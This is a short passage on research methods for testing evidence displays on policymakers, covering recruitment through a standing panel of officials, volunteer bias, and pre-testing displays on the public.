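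A standing panel such as the University of Warwick's *Policymakers Lab* would make recruitment easier. Its members are public servants and politicians from around the world who answer short online surveys for researchers. These volunteers are probably more interested in evidence than their colleagues, so a display might help a typical official less than it helps them, or more if the volunteers already needed little help.

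Researchers could also try many displays on the public and then test only the most promising ones on officials. Toma and Bell's aids helped both groups by similar amounts, which supports this approach. It could still miss a useful display, because showing every forecast helped the climate negotiators in Paris but had no significant effect on students.
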